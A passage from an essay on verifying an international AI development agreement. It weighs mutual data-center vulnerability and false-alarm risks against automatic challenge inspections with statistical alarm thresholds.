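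The AI Futures Project calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction, so being unlikely doesn't refute it. Its mutual vulnerability is meant to give each side a reason to comply, since a state that cheats could lose its own data centers. But carrying out that threat would be far too drastic a response to an odd test score. Friedman warns that vulnerable data centers could also tempt a state to strike first during a false alarm. This is a serious danger when the alarm comes from a statistical estimate.

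Negotiators could avoid part of the dispute by making inspections automatic. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention already proceed automatically unless the council votes to stop them. An AI agreement could give each side a fixed number of extra inspections a year, which it could use without having to prove anything first. If a false alarm led only to an inspection, inspectors could also use a more sensitive threshold. In the earlier example, raising the alarm at a gap of one standard error would give them a 95% chance of noticing a doubled pace after about four and a half months, plus the wait to see the model. About 16% of tests on honest developers would also raise an alarm, so the two sides would have to agree not to treat an inspection as an accusation.
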